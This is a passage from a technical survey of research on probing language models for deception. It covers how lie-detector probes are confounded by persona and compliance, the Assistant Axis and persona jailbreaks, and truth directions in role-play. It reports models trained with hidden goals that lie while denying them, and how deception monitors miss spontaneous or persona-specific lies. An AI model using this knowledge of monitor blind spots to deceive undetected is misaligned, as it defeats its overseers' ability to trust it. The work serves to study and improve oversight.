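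The researchers first tested eight earlier probes on these responses with each response under the prompt that had produced it. A probe can do well on this test without detecting falsehood, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows "You are a helpful assistant." They therefore also tested the probes with both answers under the persona prompt, as if the conspiracy theorist had given them both. The table gives AUROCs for six of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which measure how well each probe ranked true answers above false ones.

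| Training contrast | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| "Did you lie?" after instructed answers | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Paired answers (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 |

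Two of the probes drop below chance. The "Did you lie?" probe scores 0.328, which means that about two times out of three it rates the true answer as more of a lie than the false one. The DolusChat probe barely changes, as we might expect, because the prompt never predicts the label in its training data.

The kind of contrast doesn't fully determine the outcome. The two probes based on honesty instructions used the same facts and nearly the same wording, but the "dishonest" version fell to 0.438 and the "untruthful" version only to 0.824. The probes also differed in which layer they read and in how the researchers computed the direction. On Gemma 3, the "untruthful" version was instead the lower of the two, at 0.201 compared with 0.613 for the "dishonest" version.

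Moving an answer under a prompt that didn't produce it might by itself lower a probe's score. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the assistant prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then reached 0.991, and the "dishonest" probe reached 0.819. So the move alone doesn't explain the drop, and something about the persona prompt must matter.

The answers differ in wording even though they share a prompt. In the Moon landing example, the assistant's answer cites "expert consensus", while the conspiracy theorist's begins with "It's obvious". A probe that detected formal, impersonal prose could therefore still score well. A baseline trained only on the words of the answers would show how well wording predicts the label.

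### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

Under the persona prompt, a true answer is out of character. It is less probable than the false one, conflicts with the persona's beliefs and goes against the instruction to play the part. von Klinski and colleagues built a separate data set for each of these properties, in which the property always favours the false answer:

- Likelihood: the model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most of the earlier answers are wrong. By the last question, the wrong answer is more probable than the right one in every example.
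- Persona belief: the system prompt says that a character named Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora. The two answers are 42 and 13, in otherwise identical sentences.
- Compliance: the system prompt demands a number in square brackets, and the user asks for 7 + 6. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples demand round brackets, so the type of bracket doesn't give the answer away.

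| Training contrast | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" after instructed answers | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
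| Paired answers (DolusChat) | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |

All six probes fail the compliance test on Llama 3.3 70B, and most almost always rank a wrong sum in the correct brackets as the more truthful answer. The only earlier probe that passed scored 0.956, but it came from the single question "Are you being deceptive?" and scored 0.000 on persona belief, so it isn't a usable lie detector either.

There is little evidence that compliance also explains the drops under the shared persona prompt. The DolusChat probe has the lowest compliance score but the highest score under the shared prompt. Across all the earlier probes on Llama, including two versions of the one trained on statements, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.06. Obeying a rule about brackets may be too different from staying in character for one test to predict the other.

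### How a probe comes to be upside down

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can produce a score far below 0.5, which can be mistaken for evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth. In a simple game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies. In these, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. Training a probe for one means using exactly the labels one would use for the other, so the result is a single probe with two possible interpretations. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, and therefore

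AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer must then fail badly as a truth detector with rivals, whatever the model represents. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 for the true bit with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit.

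The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the mixed training set was about twice as large and included labelled examples with rivals. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the successful probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than anything we would call a belief. But neither point justifies the usual interpretation of a score near zero.

Jayabahu also found that two probes that do equally well in ordinary validation can perform very differently on other conversations. In one version of the game with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies. With rivals, the probe trained for that version scored 0.080, while the one carried over from another version scored 0.986.

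### Training on answers that disobey

If truth and obedience always go together in the training data, the obvious remedy is to add examples in which they don't. Von Klinski and colleagues started with the probe trained on true and false statements and expanded its training data with questions that have a forced answer. For example, the system prompt says "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as answers and label "Yes" as truthful, although it breaks the instruction. The models give over 99% of the probability to the false answer, so here too the truthful answer is the unlikely one.

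These questions make up a third of the training data, and negated statements make up another third. In the notation of the doubt example, a share p = 2/3 of truthful answers comply and a share q = 1/3 of false answers comply, so a difference of means would still contain a third of the original compliance gap. The new probe uses logistic regression, which can learn from the exceptions that compliance predicts the label poorly.

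On Llama 3.3 70B, this probe scored 0.980 with the original prompts and 0.976 under the shared persona prompt. It also scored 1.000 on all three confounder tests, which the researchers note is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate truth from those confounders. The persona results are better evidence because the training data contained no personas.

Much of the improvement on the persona data came from changing which token the probe reads. The original probe for true and false statements read the last token of the statement and scored 0.607 under the shared prompt. Reading the marker that ends the model's turn instead raised the score to 0.898, before the researchers had added any disobedient answers. Adding those answers then raised it from roughly 0.89 to 0.976 and accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the compliance test, from 0.105 to 1.000.

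The new probe was weaker on some personas. On Gemma 3, it scored only 0.693 for the British wizard under the shared prompt. Fictional personas had the lowest scores in all three models, possibly because the models learned about fictional worlds in great detail and facts about those worlds are entangled with facts about the real one.

Larger data sets can use the same principle. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts, most of which end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The earlier answer can be true or false, and the reply can be "Yes" or "No":

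| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| True | honest | lie |
| False | lie | honest |

The label refers to the final reply. Neither the truth of the earlier answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label, and no weighted sum of the two does. The researchers also controlled for length and the number of messages. Where a model had written its own replies, they added replies it had not written, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut.

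### Whose belief makes it a lie

The three confounder tests don't catch every problem. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. On the persona data, it scored 1.000 with the original prompts but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain.

Another possibility is that the probe responds to the beliefs of the character the model is playing. Nora's belief about 7 × 6 is a private detail that may not affect the reply, but a conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was real contradicts a central belief. From the character's point of view, that statement would be the lie, and a score of 0.171 would be roughly what we should expect.

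Whether this counts as an error depends on the definition. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie relative to the model's default belief, which is the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They checked for this belief with five samples per question and dropped questions on which the assistant was wrong. Under this definition, a falsehood told in character is a lie even if the user asked for the character. They defend this on the practical grounds that users see the same false content whatever caused it. But users also see false content when the model makes an honest mistake, so this argument better supports flagging false statements than calling them lies.

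Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, label such cases the opposite way. They tested two published deception probes on text that sounds deceptive or false but they count as honest, including sarcasm, recitation, translation and answers to a request for wrong answers only. The probes often raised false alarms. Some tests used personas, so a flat-earther's claim could be labelled a lie in one study and honest in the other. A probe that did very well on von Klinski and colleagues' data might therefore do badly on these tests. Gupta and colleagues also argue that benchmarks based on role-play don't clearly separate deceiving someone from following instructions.

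Whether a probe detects a lie can depend on which persona is active. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users, it behaved like the original model. Their probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers, but only 2% when the model gave free users the same denial. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may not "believe" that it has the hidden goal. If so, a probe could miss a harmful goal because nobody tested the persona that has it.

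The persona study used only single-turn conversations, and truth directions can also change over a longer one.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Most of the training sets described so far contain lies that the researchers requested or wrote, but a deployed monitor would have to catch lies that a model tells without being asked to. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared the two kinds by having Llama models write truthful and deceptive replies to DolusChat scenarios. Most of the deceptive replies followed an added instruction to deceive, but 271 of 2,979 from Llama-3.1-8B and 122 of 2,928 from Llama-3.3-70B were spontaneous.

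They measured how often a deceptive reply scored as more deceptive than the truthful reply to the same scenario. For instructed deception, the figure was between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous deception it was much lower, whether they had trained the detector on the model's own replies or on DolusChat's ready-made ones:

| Model | Trained on the model's own replies | Trained on ready-made replies |
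|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |

At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. Its overall AUROC for the larger model was still 0.98. This is possible because only about 4% of that model's deceptive replies were spontaneous. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and at chance on spontaneous ones would also have an overall AUROC of 0.98 (1 − 0.04 × 0.5).

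The spontaneous lies may have been harder to detect because they were milder. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply. In one scenario, both replies revealed in nearly the same words that explosives had passed through a checkpoint, and the detector gave both a score of 0.09. It is debatable whether the reply labelled deceptive was a lie. The researchers therefore don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, but it does show that a detector's performance on instructed lies is a poor predictor of its performance on these cases.

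*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found better transfer in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some scenarios told the model to deceive (instructed deception), and others only gave it an incentive (spontaneous deception). A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on honest and deceptive replies) of 0.980 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.893 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.934 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

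Luikham labelled the instructed replies by their instruction, while a language model labelled the spontaneous ones by their content. A probe trained on instructed replies could therefore learn to recognise the instruction or its effects on style. The weakness was much clearer when Luikham trained a probe to sort instructed replies into fabrications, omissions and honest replies. On spontaneous replies, this probe recognised 99.5% of the honest ones but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

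The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. To interpret a cosine of about 0.5, suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length c and a setting-specific part of length r, with all three parts perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the two directions is then c² / (c² + r²), which equals 0.5 when c = r. Each direction would be half shared and half specific, with a cosine of 0.71 to the shared part. The shared part could represent deception, but it could also represent a conflict with the system prompt, which stated the true fact in every scenario.

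### Instruction pairs and types of lie

If an instruction is the only difference between the two halves of a contrast set, its wording should matter a great deal. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, sets of facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

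Natarajan and colleagues may be right to conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement, but the variance figures can't establish this. Both halves of the contrast set contain the same facts, which largely cancel out, so changing the facts should have little effect whether a probe tracks intent or the wording of the instruction. In Noël's experiment with announcements of a test, the directions similarly depended far more on the framing than on the task.

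The probe trained on the usual contrast pair, an honest person and a deceptive person, worked badly in some settings. It scored 0.374 on one part of the MASK benchmark, in which a role or other pressure gives the model a reason to lie. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and is asked whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, much as other probes did with true answers under a persona prompt. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly.

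Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and concealment. Across ten data sets, the usual pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each data set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, and the score on the MASK data rose from 0.374 to 0.697. This method exaggerates the benefit, so they also chose a pair on half of each data set and tested it on the other half. The chosen pair was the best of the 16 on the second half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

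They then tested whether a probe works best on the type of lie named in its instructions. On artificial data for each type, the matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected from random rankings. The types are therefore partly distinct. But several probes with very different instructions, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave nearly the same scores, so there are probably fewer distinct directions than named types of lie.

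*Beyond Liars' Bench* gives less reason to expect a simple match. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations from DolusChat and tested them on four other kinds of deception. The best training type changed with the test set and the layer, and mixing all three types never gave the best result. The researchers didn't test the differences for statistical significance, so the exact ranking of training types may not be reliable.

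One of the four test sets contains questions about whether a model knows how to do something hazardous, and a false denial counts as a lie. On this set, most of the probes that Moustafa and colleagues trained on DolusChat for the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually ranked the false denials as more honest than the truthful answers. Probes trained on part of the same test set reached about 0.95, so the activations did contain information that distinguishes the two.

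Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way from ordinary fabrications. Obedience may be a simpler explanation. A model trained to avoid helping with dangerous tasks follows that training when it denies knowing how to do them, just as "[11]" follows the rule about brackets. A test could distinguish between these explanations by varying the truth of the denial separately from the danger of the task.

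## Separating the assistant from other speakers

A claim that the Moon landing was staged may be a lie when the assistant makes it and an honest opinion when the model is playing a conspiracy theorist. To tell these apart, a probe would have to detect who is speaking, which is hard to isolate because other things usually change with the speaker. In real conversations, users mostly ask questions, assistants mostly explain, and characters the model plays perform. Role is part of tenor, so it helps determine register, and the chat format also labels each turn with its role.

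Suppose a user asks why their bread didn't rise. The assistant explains that inactive yeast is a common cause and suggests checking the water temperature. A model playing a pirate answers, "Yer yeast be dead as Davy Jones." Contrasting the two answers would mix the change of speaker with the change from plain English to pirate dialect.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction that separates a model's default assistant from the characters it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive. They used five system prompts per role and asked 240 questions under each, for 1,200 answers per role. The default assistant answered the same questions, either without a system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

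A language model then judged which answers were fully in character. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of those answers to get one vector μᵣ per role, and computed

a = μ₀ − (1/R) Σ μᵣ

Here μ₀ is the average for the default assistant and R is the number of roles with enough usable answers. This is a difference of means with many kinds of negatives. One role's quirks, such as the pirate's dialect, have little effect on the average across roles. But anything that most roles share and the default assistant lacks stays in the difference, however many roles the researcher adds.

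The axis resembles the main line of variation among the roles, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Consultants, reviewers and analysts lie near the assistant end of that line, and bards, ghosts and hermits lie near the other. Among personality traits, "transparent" and "grounded" point toward the assistant, while "enigmatic" and "dramatic" point away from it.

Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt other personas. When Qwen was assigned the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. With moderate steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. Steering toward the assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a villainous persona. Without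 steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

Lu and colleagues also developed a gentler intervention called activation capping, which changes an activation h only when its projection on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The vector v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5, the formula adds 2v to raise a projection of 3 to 5, and leaves a projection of 6 unchanged. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

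### Identity or explanatory register

Unlike a bard, the default assistant explains things in orderly, fairly formal prose, so the axis could separate expository from literary writing at least as much as it separates the assistant from other speakers.

Several of Lu and colleagues' results fit this reading. In simulated conversations, requests for checklists, technical explanations and how-to advice kept the activations near the assistant end, while requests for a particular authorial voice moved them away. In one conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen to play a broker of insider information. A question about the character's background lowered the projection, and requests for explanations then raised it back into the assistant's range.

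Register can't easily explain all of these results, though. Alex Carter's introduction is plain professional prose, so the model's stated identity changed with little visible change in style. Dangerous instructions can also be expository, yet steering toward the assistant made the models give harmless answers instead. Qwen had consistently given unethical information earlier, but after the explanations had moved the broker back along the axis, it refused a question about fake passports in half of the reruns. The axis probably contains both identity and register, and these experiments don't show how much of each.

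The consultants and analysts lie near the assistant and write like it, but this is only weak evidence that the main line of variation reflects register. The models often kept describing themselves as AI when given these roles, and the main line of variation includes partly played roles as well as fully played ones. Consultants may therefore lie near the assistant because the model was still partly acting as the assistant.

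A crossed design would separate the two properties. The examples and scores below are invented. The score in the last column is the sum of 1 point for being the assistant and 2 points for explanatory register.

| Speaker | Register | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | explanatory | "Tides rise because the Moon's gravity pulls on the oceans." | 3 |
| Assistant | literary | "The Moon leans close, and the grey sea climbs to meet her." | 1 |
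| Played sailor | explanatory | The same sentence as the assistant's explanation | 2 |
| Played sailor | literary | The same line as the assistant's verse | 0 |

The assistant scores 1 point more than the sailor when averaged over register, and explanation scores 2 points more than verse when averaged over speaker. A sailor explaining tides would therefore score as more assistant-like than the assistant writing verse. The Assistant Axis mostly compares the first row with the last, though it also includes some roles that explain, such as teachers. In the notation of the doubt example, if the assistant always explained and a third of the characters did too, two thirds of the register gap would remain.

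Both speakers produce identical sentences, so the wording can't identify the speaker. The system prompts still differ, so the design also needs several phrasings of each role. A check that uses the existing answers would take less work. Each role has far more text than the 400 or so tokens needed for stable scores on Biber's dimensions, so one could find roles whose answers have the same register and compare their projections.

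Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Many Are My Names* that a model represents the two properties separately. They compared Gemma 3 4B as the default assistant, as one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and as the writer of a story. The assistant and the personas received many of the same user messages. The researchers looked for SAE features at the words "you" and "I" and at the tokens between turns. Among the features found between turns, they discarded any that disappeared when "You are" was changed to "You're" or "Respond as".

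They then steered with each remaining feature and sorted them by effect. "Tone" features made the text more formal, childlike or gritty. "Assistant-inducing" features brought out the assistant, in some cases by making a persona admit to being an AI.

| Layer | Tone features | Assistant-inducing features |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 17 | 48 | 5 |
| 22 | 36 | 2 |

Most tone features appear later in the network than the assistant-inducing ones, which would be surprising if the assistant were only a tone of voice. However, the sorting exaggerates the separation, because each feature went into a single class even if it affected both tone and identity. Some assistant-inducing features also changed only a persona's manner, for instance by making a janitor or a dog keep offering help while staying in character.

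Danilov and colleagues also found that personas share 44 features with the assistant at layer 17, whereas story characters share only 7. If the larger models behave similarly, subtracting played roles from the assistant removes much of what the model uses for the assistant, because the model uses it for the roles too. The Assistant Axis would then capture only the part of the assistant that differs from its roles.

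Other evidence also suggests that role and style are closely linked inside the model. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) traced six personas, including an evil one and a humorous one, to three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Switching off these and other strongly contributing heads sharply reduced the personas but left general knowledge intact. The paper calls them "style modulation heads", but it didn't vary persona and style independently, so the heads may affect both or mainly one. Role labels and style coincide in ordinary conversation data. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) trained probes on identical text under different role labels, and the probes still responded to the style of a text. Balanced training data therefore may not be enough to produce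 a direction for role alone.

### The axis in 31 languages

If the axis represented the assistant independently of wording, it should be much the same in any language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested this in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* by extracting the axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. They used 30 of the roles and 50 questions, translated by GPT-5.6 Sol. This smaller sample was sufficient in English, where the new axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one.

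The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two independent extractions agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so noise explains little of the gap. The standard correction divides the measured cosine by the square root of the product of the two agreements:

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.41

Agreement was higher for languages with more text on the web, averaging 0.846 for high-resource languages and 0.577 for low-resource ones. The judge also rated 82% of the role-play answers as fully in character in high-resource languages, but only 38% in low-resource ones. Agreement followed the same trend when answers that weren't fully in character were included, so filtering them out doesn't explain it. But no human checked the translations, and a prompt that sounds natural in Spanish may sound stilted in Swahili.

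Yoo and colleagues also estimated which words each axis makes the model more likely to produce. In 26 languages, the word most closely associated with the assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies", and Chinese literary terms dominated the other end. This supports the idea that the axis partly contrasts exposition with literature. Some of the vocabulary may also come from the questions, which included how to reform global economic systems.

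Steering with the English axis transferred fairly well to other languages. The researchers combined harmful requests in nine languages with a jailbreak that assigns an amoral persona. Strong steering toward the assistant lowered the rate of clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%, and at that strength the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. Steering away from the assistant produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help with the local axis than with the English one. This difference is statistically significant but small, given how far apart the directions can be.

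The English threshold for capping did not transfer to other languages. The default assistant's average projection was above it only in English, so capping would alter even ordinary answers in the other 30 languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default assistant is closer to role-playing in low-resource languages. A simpler possibility is that text in another language shifts all activations along the English axis, whoever is speaking, just as a change of data set can shift a harmful-request detector's scores. Comparing the assistant with played roles in the same language avoids that problem.

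### Whose opinion a truth probe finds

Directions for truth can depend on the speaker too. An early example comes from contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022 that looks for a model's knowledge without labels. It gives the model each question with both possible answers, x⁺ and x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The formula rewards a probe for giving the two answers probabilities that add up to 1 and for being confident. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that this condition isn't specific to knowledge. If h is any yes-or-no property of the question, with a value of 1 or 0, then setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms zero, even if h records whether the question ends with the word "banana".

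The same thing happened in an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, who asked Chinchilla-70B whether film reviews were positive. Each prompt also included the opinion of a character named Alice, randomly set to positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Chinchilla's activations formed two groups according to her opinion, with a smaller difference by sentiment within each group. The prompt made her opinion unusually prominent by describing her as an expert whom everyone copies. An instruction-tuned model gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated her view several times.

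A probe trained with labels is more likely to find truth, but its scores might still change when the model plays a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements on matched topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Because both kinds of statements are false, any difference in how the role changes their scores reflects what the character would believe.

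For all 15 personas, the statements that the character would believe kept higher truth scores under a persona prompt than the others did. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43. They were therefore at about 0.38 before the model learned the role. Old errors such as the aether are common in books, so a truth direction that partly tracks probable text would score them above other falsehoods.

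More intensive character training changed the model's behaviour more than it changed the probe's truth scores. The scores rose by 0.12, but the model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after the simpler fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow. Their conclusion agrees with the earlier test of false-believing personas, where a probe trained on true and false statements barely changed when both answers appeared under the persona prompt.

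Longer conversations can have a much stronger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B and measured

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the other answer. A negative margin means that the probe ranks the answers the wrong way round. A simple announcement that it was "opposite day", followed by two examples, was enough to make it negative. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the direction couldn't simply follow whichever answer the situation called for.

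The improved direction still reversed during a conversation in which the model spoke of the power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. It reversed only for questions related to the conversation, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. In another conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Both debaters were language models in the same discussion, so register is unlikely to explain the swings. The shift was much weaker after science-fiction stories that Gemini 2.5 had written and the researchers presented as the tested model's replies to a user's request.

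The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly gave the model a role and then a separate statement, whereas Lampinen and colleagues asked about claims the model appeared to have been making for several turns. Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect, so the reversals didn't depend on the model having written those turns itself. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A truth probe that works on single questions therefore needs testing on long conversations, with questions about the claims under discussion.

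### Emotions of the current speaker

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a crossed design to find out whose emotions a model represents. They generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. Neither speaker's role predicted the emotion. For each of 171 emotions, the researchers then extracted four directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

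| | Activations from the human's turns | Activations from the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | current speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | other speaker | current speaker |

The two "current speaker" directions were very similar, and so were the two "other speaker" directions, but the pairs were nearly perpendicular to each other. The model seems to distinguish the emotion of whoever is speaking from the emotion of the other participant, with no special direction for the assistant's emotions. Replacing the human and the assistant with two generic characters gave almost the same directions.

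A simpler contrast between calm and agitated assistant turns would have produced a direction that someone could easily name "the assistant's calm". The crossed data show that it would also respond to a calm user during the user's own turn. A similar test could show whether parts of the Assistant Axis are specific to the assistant or respond to any calm, methodical speaker.

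## Finding reasoning features with sparse autoencoders

Many recent language models write out their working before they answer. In this text, called a chain of thought, a model may split a problem into parts, try an idea and abandon it. Several research groups have looked for SAE features that represent such reasoning, usually by comparing chains of thought with other text and keeping the features that are more active on the chains of thought. Here is an invented passage of each kind:

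- Reasoning: "First, I need to find out how many eggs she has now. She had 12 and used 5, so she has 7."
- Other text: "The museum reopened in May after a long renovation of its east wing."

Only the first passage contains an inference. But it also deals with arithmetic and includes a first-person plan, so a feature that responds to the words "I need to" would separate the two passages as well as one that responds to the inference.

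The choice of text matters at two stages. Researchers first train the dictionary on a large collection of text, and a pattern that is rare in that collection may never get its own feature. They later use a contrast set to pick a few features out of thousands, and an unsuitable contrast set can lead them to the wrong features even when the dictionary contains the right ones.

### Ranking features by their response to worked solutions

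*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the features that this kind of contrast selects. The main experiments used two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with ready-made dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 entries. The reasoning text was either worked solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems or about 6,000 worked answers to general questions. The comparison text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and academic writing.

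Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of at most 64 tokens from each source and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, the same formula as the gap g in the register audit. They kept the top 100 features for each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning text). The average d of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. Individually, the features are modest detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.667 in one configuration where the average d was 0.83.

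The two halves of this contrast set differ in much more than reasoning. Language models wrote the mathematics solutions, while people wrote most of the Pile, and the topics and genres have little in common. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the ranking. Each percentage is the share of passages in which a feature is active.

| Feature responds to | Worked solutions | Web text | d against web text | Repair instructions | d against repair instructions |
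|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I need to" | 60% | 5% | 1.45 | 60% | 0 |
| An inference in any wording | 40% | 10% | 0.74 | 10% | 0.74 |

The features that rank highest depend on the contrast set, even when the dictionary stays the same. The feature for the phrase ranks well above the feature for the inference when the contrast set is web text, but it drops out if the web text is replaced with first-person repair instructions that use the phrase equally often.

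The other half of the contrast also affects which features are found. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics solutions with answers to general questions, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features stayed the same in the Gemma 3 models. They also scored features by their highest activation, which may favour features that respond to cues, because a feature that responds to one word can score as high as one that stays active throughout an argument.

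### Inserting a few tokens

If a feature represents reasoning, adding three words to a text without reasoning should not activate it much. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. They tried eight ways of inserting them, including placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text and adding a three-token phrase. For each method, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, and they classified the feature by its largest response across the eight methods.

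The table combines the 100 candidates from each of the 14 main configurations.

| Response to the inserted tokens | Share of all candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | 26% | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues report that between 45% and 90% of candidates responded to the tokens. This range includes small responses and is based on the best of eight attempts. With 500 passages in each group, fewer than 1% of unresponsive features would reach a d of 0.2 by chance in any of the eight attempts, so the size of the response is a bigger concern than chance. A feature with a d of 0.9 between the two corpora and 0.2 after the insertion must respond mostly to something other than the tokens.

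For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, inserting tokens raised the candidate features' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on mathematical reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 measured on reasoning, so a few very active features seem to dominate the mean.

The comparison also lacks a condition with unrelated tokens, so some of the increase might come from disturbing the text, although this is unlikely to explain the large responses. In two older models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the tokens produced large responses in only 1% to 8% of candidates, so strong dependence on single tokens isn't a general property of such features.

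### Counterexamples and paraphrases

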